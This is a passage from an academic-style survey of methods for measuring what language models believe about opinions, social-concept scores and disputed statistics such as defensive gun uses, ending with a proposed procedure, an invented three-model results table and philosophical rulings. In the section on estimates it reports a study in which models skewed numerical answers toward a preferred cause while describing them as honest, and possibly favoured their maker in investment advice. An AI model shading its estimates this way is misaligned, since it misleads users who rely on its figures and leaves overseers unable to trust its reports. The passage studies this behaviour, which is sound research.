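In most experiments on language models and contested social questions, researchers asked for opinions or scores instead of estimates. These experiments are still relevant to belief about ill-defined quantities, because the researchers also had to decide which of a model's conflicting answers, if any, to treat as its own.

### Opinions under a forced choice

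The best-known criticism of this research is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It examines the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this test used prompts meant to make the models pick an option.

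When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides and only 6 percent were refusals. Forcing a choice turns all of these replies into apparent opinions, much as leaving "don't know" off a survey conceals respondents' ignorance.

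The forced answers also depended on small changes in wording. GPT-3.5's answer to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Its answers were inconsistent in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. When the prompt required something like a blog post instead of a choice between options, GPT-3.5's answers went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a Mistral model's did so on 23. Neither model's answers switched in the other direction on any statement.

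A one-way shift suggests that the format itself influenced the answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) names acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement comes up, as one possible cause, and therefore collects free text as well as multiple-choice answers. But Röttger and colleagues suspected that the models also had a general tendency to disagree when writing freely, so the free text isn't necessarily closer to what a model believes.

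After the rewording, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, although their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The multiple-choice results were therefore better evidence for the general direction of the models' answers than for any exact position. Röttger and colleagues recommended making only local claims about how a model answers in a particular setting.

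These models are now old, and later findings are mixed. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), David Rozado found in 2024 that models' political leanings kept the same direction across many questionnaires. *Style over Story* (2025) cites a later study in which Rozado found that questionnaires and analyses of models' writing gave similar results. But *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists several recent studies in which measured positions changed with the wording, the order of the options, the persona, the user's identity or the model version.

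Some of the disagreement may come from counting a model's failure to answer as a position. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely models were to avoid a political question separately from which way they leaned when they answered. They found that a small Llama model and GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides. Researchers who ask models for numbers should likewise record how often a model gives a figure separately from what the figure is.

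Forced choices are still useful for prediction. *QSTN* (2025) compares eight ways of getting models to predict how Americans would answer questions about politics, and recommends first trying the ones that restrict a model to the listed options. But predicting other people's answers well doesn't show that a model has an opinion of its own.

### Scores for social concepts

Social scientists also use models to score texts for concepts such as toxicity, and the scores depend on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score the same texts on 16 scales, such as 1 to 5 and −2 to +2. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. The scores differed by about 0.10 on average, and about a fifth of the texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the range. For toxicity,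 29 to 40 percent moved.

Scales with negative numbers caused particular trouble for toxicity ratings. The models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", even when it was the midpoint. If a model gives a harmless comment 0 on a scale from −5 to +5, the converted score is 0.5, which is moderately toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same answer converts to 0. The model may have judged the comment the same way both times and only misread one of the scales, so different results from two elicitation methods don't necessarily show that the model has conflicting beliefs.

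Jo and colleagues expected detailed criteria to steady the scores if vague concepts were making them unstable, but the criteria made almost no difference. A definition in the prompt can settle which quantity the question is about, but the model still has to turn its judgement into a number, and the scale can distort that step.

Models also favour certain numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, and one Llama model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. They suspect a bias from training. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent". They got better measurements by averaging over all the scores the model might have given, weighted by probability:

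s = Σ_k k · P(k) / Σ_k P(k)

If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.1, its most likely score is 8 but its average is 6.9. A model's estimates of defensive gun uses may bunch in the same way around figures such as 500,000, so a researcher shouldn't take a repeated round number as a sign of firm belief.

Averaging over prompts can also make a model's answers steadier. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 20 versions of the same instruction to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. Its accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808. Its accuracy varied less when it judged whether political claims were true, where it could draw on stored facts. Taking the majority verdict of ten prompts cut the variation by about 90 percent. But when a quantity is ill-defined, different wordings may suggest different definitions,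 and the average would then be steady but not answer any one question.

Researchers often publish such scores with little checking. In the journal articles that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 measurement tasks. For 28 of the other 42, they used only one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with another measure of the same concept, such as human labels. Some of these comparisons were very small, covering as few as 50 of 68,000 posts.

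*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) reports disagreement more openly. A panel of models rated political positions from −10 to +10, using stated definitions. The paper normally gives the median, but it gives a range for the 53 of 1,108 ratings on which the models diverged sharply. The range describes disagreement among the models, and need not be what any one of them believes.

### Estimates of disputed statistics

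None of this work is about how many of something there are. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers asked models for a disputed statistic under several definitions and tested whether the models acted on their answers, though a few studies come close.

Hobor and colleagues asked for population statistics that nobody had published in the form requested, so that models couldn't simply repeat them. On health questions, the models' typical estimate was 18.0 percent when the typical true value was 40.3 percent. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also tests models' probabilistic estimates of real-world quantities. In both studies, the researchers had correct answers to compare with the estimates. Most of the responses without usable numbers in Hobor and colleagues' study were requests for clarification or more information, which would also be a sensible response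 to a question about a disputed statistic that lacks a definition.

*High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, includes a question whose answer is fairly settled, although its subject is of a disputed kind. Asked how many Jewish people were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The auditors marked this only partly correct because the established number is around 33,000. A wide range is a fault when historians have a well-supported figure, but for defensive gun uses, a range may be the most accurate answer available.

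*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember that sources disagree. Each of its 1,094 questions has two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52.4 percent of the questions and only one of them on nearly all the rest. Models tended to recall the account that more documents supported. A model that always answers "2.5 million" may therefore be failing to recall the lower estimates rather than rejecting them.

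A researcher could also give the model conflicting estimates. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimate a quantity, such as how common a disease is. The models then have to give a single figure. This is a good way to study how a model weighs evidence, but it doesn't show what the model would have said without the conversation.

An estimate can also reflect a model's preference for one outcome. *Value Leakage* tested this by asking models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, while telling them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the donation, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did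 so about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent. In one case where a figure under 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 worked its way down from 54 million to 36 million while describing its estimates as honest.

The researchers also asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years, which is ill-defined because people disagree about what would count as popping. Claude models gave lower probabilities to a user who was thinking of investing in Anthropic, the company that makes them, than to one considering another company. The models may have been favouring Anthropic, but the researchers note that they sometimes took the question to be about the named company's prospects. When a question has no fixed meaning, a model's answer can change in the same way whether the model is biased or is interpreting the question differently.

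### A combined procedure

Applying all the criteria to defensive gun uses starts with definitions. Suppose a researcher counts incidents in one calendar year in which an American civilian used a gun against someone they believed was committing a crime. She writes three versions:

- Any use: the defender mentioned, showed or fired a gun.
- Shown or fired: the defender showed or fired it.
- Fired: the defender fired it.

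Each class of incidents contains the next, so the estimates must not increase down the list. She also asks for the total without giving a definition, to see whether the model responds with an estimate based on one definition, a range or a clarifying question.

For each version, she then asks for a yearly total, a daily number and a comparison with something police record, such as burglaries, each in a new conversation. Some prompts should read like messages from ordinary users, because models may recognise a test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that language models distinguished templated prompts from real ones more sharply than people did, although it is not known whether this changes the models' answers. She always allows the model to decline.

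As a control, she uses the same format to ask how many harbour disputes occur each year in a country that doesn't exist. She shows a slot machine stopping on 50,000 before some of the questions and on 5 million before others, and calculates the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale. Because of the giraffe experiment, she also repeats some questions with a donation that depends on the answer.

Next she describes a free national service that will give legal advice once after every incident of the stated kind, with each adviser able to handle 200 incidents a year. She asks the model how many advisers the service should hire. Multiplying the answer by 200 gives the yearly total that the model's decision implies.

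If she has access to the weights, she applies a probe to the claim "there were more than 500,000" under each definition, bearing in mind that the probe was trained on settled facts. Finally, she asks the model for 95 percent intervals for related figures that agencies will soon publish, such as hospital admissions for gunshot wounds. If the model's errors about gun uses are similar, the results show how far to trust its stated precision.

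### Three models

The table gives invented results for three models. The figures are medians over many conversations, and each model gave about the same total whichever way the researcher asked.

| Test | Repeating model | Anchored model | Estimating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 2.5 million | 1 million | 900,000 |
| Shown or fired | 2.5 million | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Fired | 2.5 million | 100,000 | 40,000 |
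| No definition given | 2.5 million | 1 million | 40,000 to 900,000, depending on what counts |
| Any use, after the slot machine shows 50,000 | 2.5 million | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Any use, after it shows 5 million | 2.5 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Anchoring index, any use | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Anchoring index, harbour disputes | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Total implied by hiring, shown or fired | 100,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
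| Total implied by hiring, fired | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Probe's verdict on "more than 500,000" | true on every definition | changes with the slot machine | no clear verdict |
| Intervals that contain the published figure | 85% | 30% | 60% |

The repeating model has the most consistent answers, the best resistance to anchors and the best calibration. But its three totals can all be right only if every defender who mentioned a gun also fired it. Its hiring decisions also don't reflect the figure, since it recommends 500 advisers and 2.5 million incidents would require 12,500. Its calibration is good mainly because hospital admissions change little from year to year. These results support saying that the model believes 2.5 million is a published estimate. They don't show that it believes this is the experts' usual estimate, since it may have memorized only the most famous one.

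The anchored model's three estimates keep the same proportions as before. After the slot machine stops on 5 million, they are 5 million, 3 million and 500,000, and the model recommends 15,000 advisers for incidents in which someone showed or fired a gun. After the slot machine stops on 50,000, the model recommends 600. Its anchoring index is almost as high for gun uses as for imaginary harbour disputes, so there is very little reason to attribute to it a belief about the total.

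The model may still believe something less exact. If anchors of 12 and 80 billion never push its estimate of the total below 100,000 or above 10 million, the researcher can attribute a belief that the total lies in that range. If they move the estimate as easily as the earlier anchors did, she should attribute no belief about the total's size. The model may also believe that defenders fire in about a tenth of incidents, since the earlier anchors didn't change that share. To check, she can show it a slot machine that displays percentages and then ask for the share directly.

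The estimating model's results support three beliefs, one for each definition, because its decisions use the same totals as its answers and the anchors barely move them. Its intervals are too narrow, though, so it is overconfident about all three counts. For the undefined total, the results support only a belief about a range, which should run from somewhat below 40,000 to somewhat above 900,000 because both ends are estimates. If the model had answered 300,000 whenever the prompt gave no definition, and explained that it was counting guns shown or fired, that answer would have expressed its belief about the total under that definition.

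### Rulings when the criteria conflict

Each of the three models does well on some criteria and badly on others, and theories of belief differ on which criterion to set aside.

A representationalist looks for an internal state that carries information about the incidents and that the model uses. She gives most weight to representational stability and to use inside the model, and treats the model's answers as evidence about both. In the repeating model, the probe detects a stable state, but she must still find out what it represents. If shifting that state changes what the model says about published surveys but not its hiring advice, she will conclude that the belief is about the surveys. In the anchored model, the state that produces the total carries information about a slot machine, so she will deny that it is a belief about gun uses.

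The estimating model behaves more like a believer than the other two, but the probe's result is unclear, so she has to suspend judgement. The probe may be at fault, so she could look for the estimate without one. To do this, she would copy hidden states from a conversation about guns fired into a conversation about any use of a gun. If the stated total and the number of advisers both fall by the same factor, and unrelated answers stay the same, she has good evidence that the model has an internal estimate and uses it. She doesn't need to know the true count for this test.

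Interpretationists ask which beliefs best explain everything the model does, so consistency and use matter most to them, and they do not need the probe. For the repeating model, a belief that there were 2.5 million incidents wrongly predicts its hiring advice. A belief that people quote this figure explains its answers and predicts nothing about hiring, so interpretationists will choose that one. They will also readily accept that the estimating model has its three beliefs, and will regard its narrow intervals as a flaw in beliefs it still has.

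The anchored model is the hard case for him. In a conversation that began with the slot machine landing on 5 million, a belief in 5 million incidents predicts the model's daily rates, comparisons and hiring advice very well. If, like Chalmers, he thinks each conversation has its own believer, he may have to accept that the believer in this conversation briefly holds that belief. Lewis's version of charity gives him a reason to refuse, because nobody should form a belief about gun uses from a slot machine. But irrelevant numbers also shift people's estimates, and we still usually say that people believe the estimates they end up with. It is probably better to accept the belief for that conversation but deny that the model as a whole has it.

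A pragmatist asks only whether attributing a belief to a model is good enough for some purpose. Much of the research on models' opinions already works this way. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use words such as "personality" and "values" for patterns in a model's output, without claiming that the model has corresponding psychological states. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' ratings of political messages as a behavioural proxy and makes no claim about changes in belief.

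For a pragmatist, the weight of each criterion depends on who is asking. An editor who wants to know which figure readers will get from the repeating model can say that it thinks there are 2.5 million defensive gun uses. The director of the legal service can't say this, because the model's hiring advice implies a total 25 times smaller. Saying that the anchored model thinks there are a million would mislead even the editor, since readers often mention numbers in their questions and these shift the model's answer. The director can use the estimating model without a probe if she allows a wider margin than it suggests. But an investigator who suspects that the model gave the public a figure it didn't believe can't rely on its answers, and would need evidence from inside the model.

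A drawback of the pragmatist's flexibility is that the editor and the director reach opposite verdicts about the same repeating model. They can avoid contradicting each other by stating their purpose, for instance by saying that it is useful to treat the model as if it believes the figure is 2.5 million when predicting its answers. But that is a claim about how to predict the model, and it could be true of a model with no beliefs.
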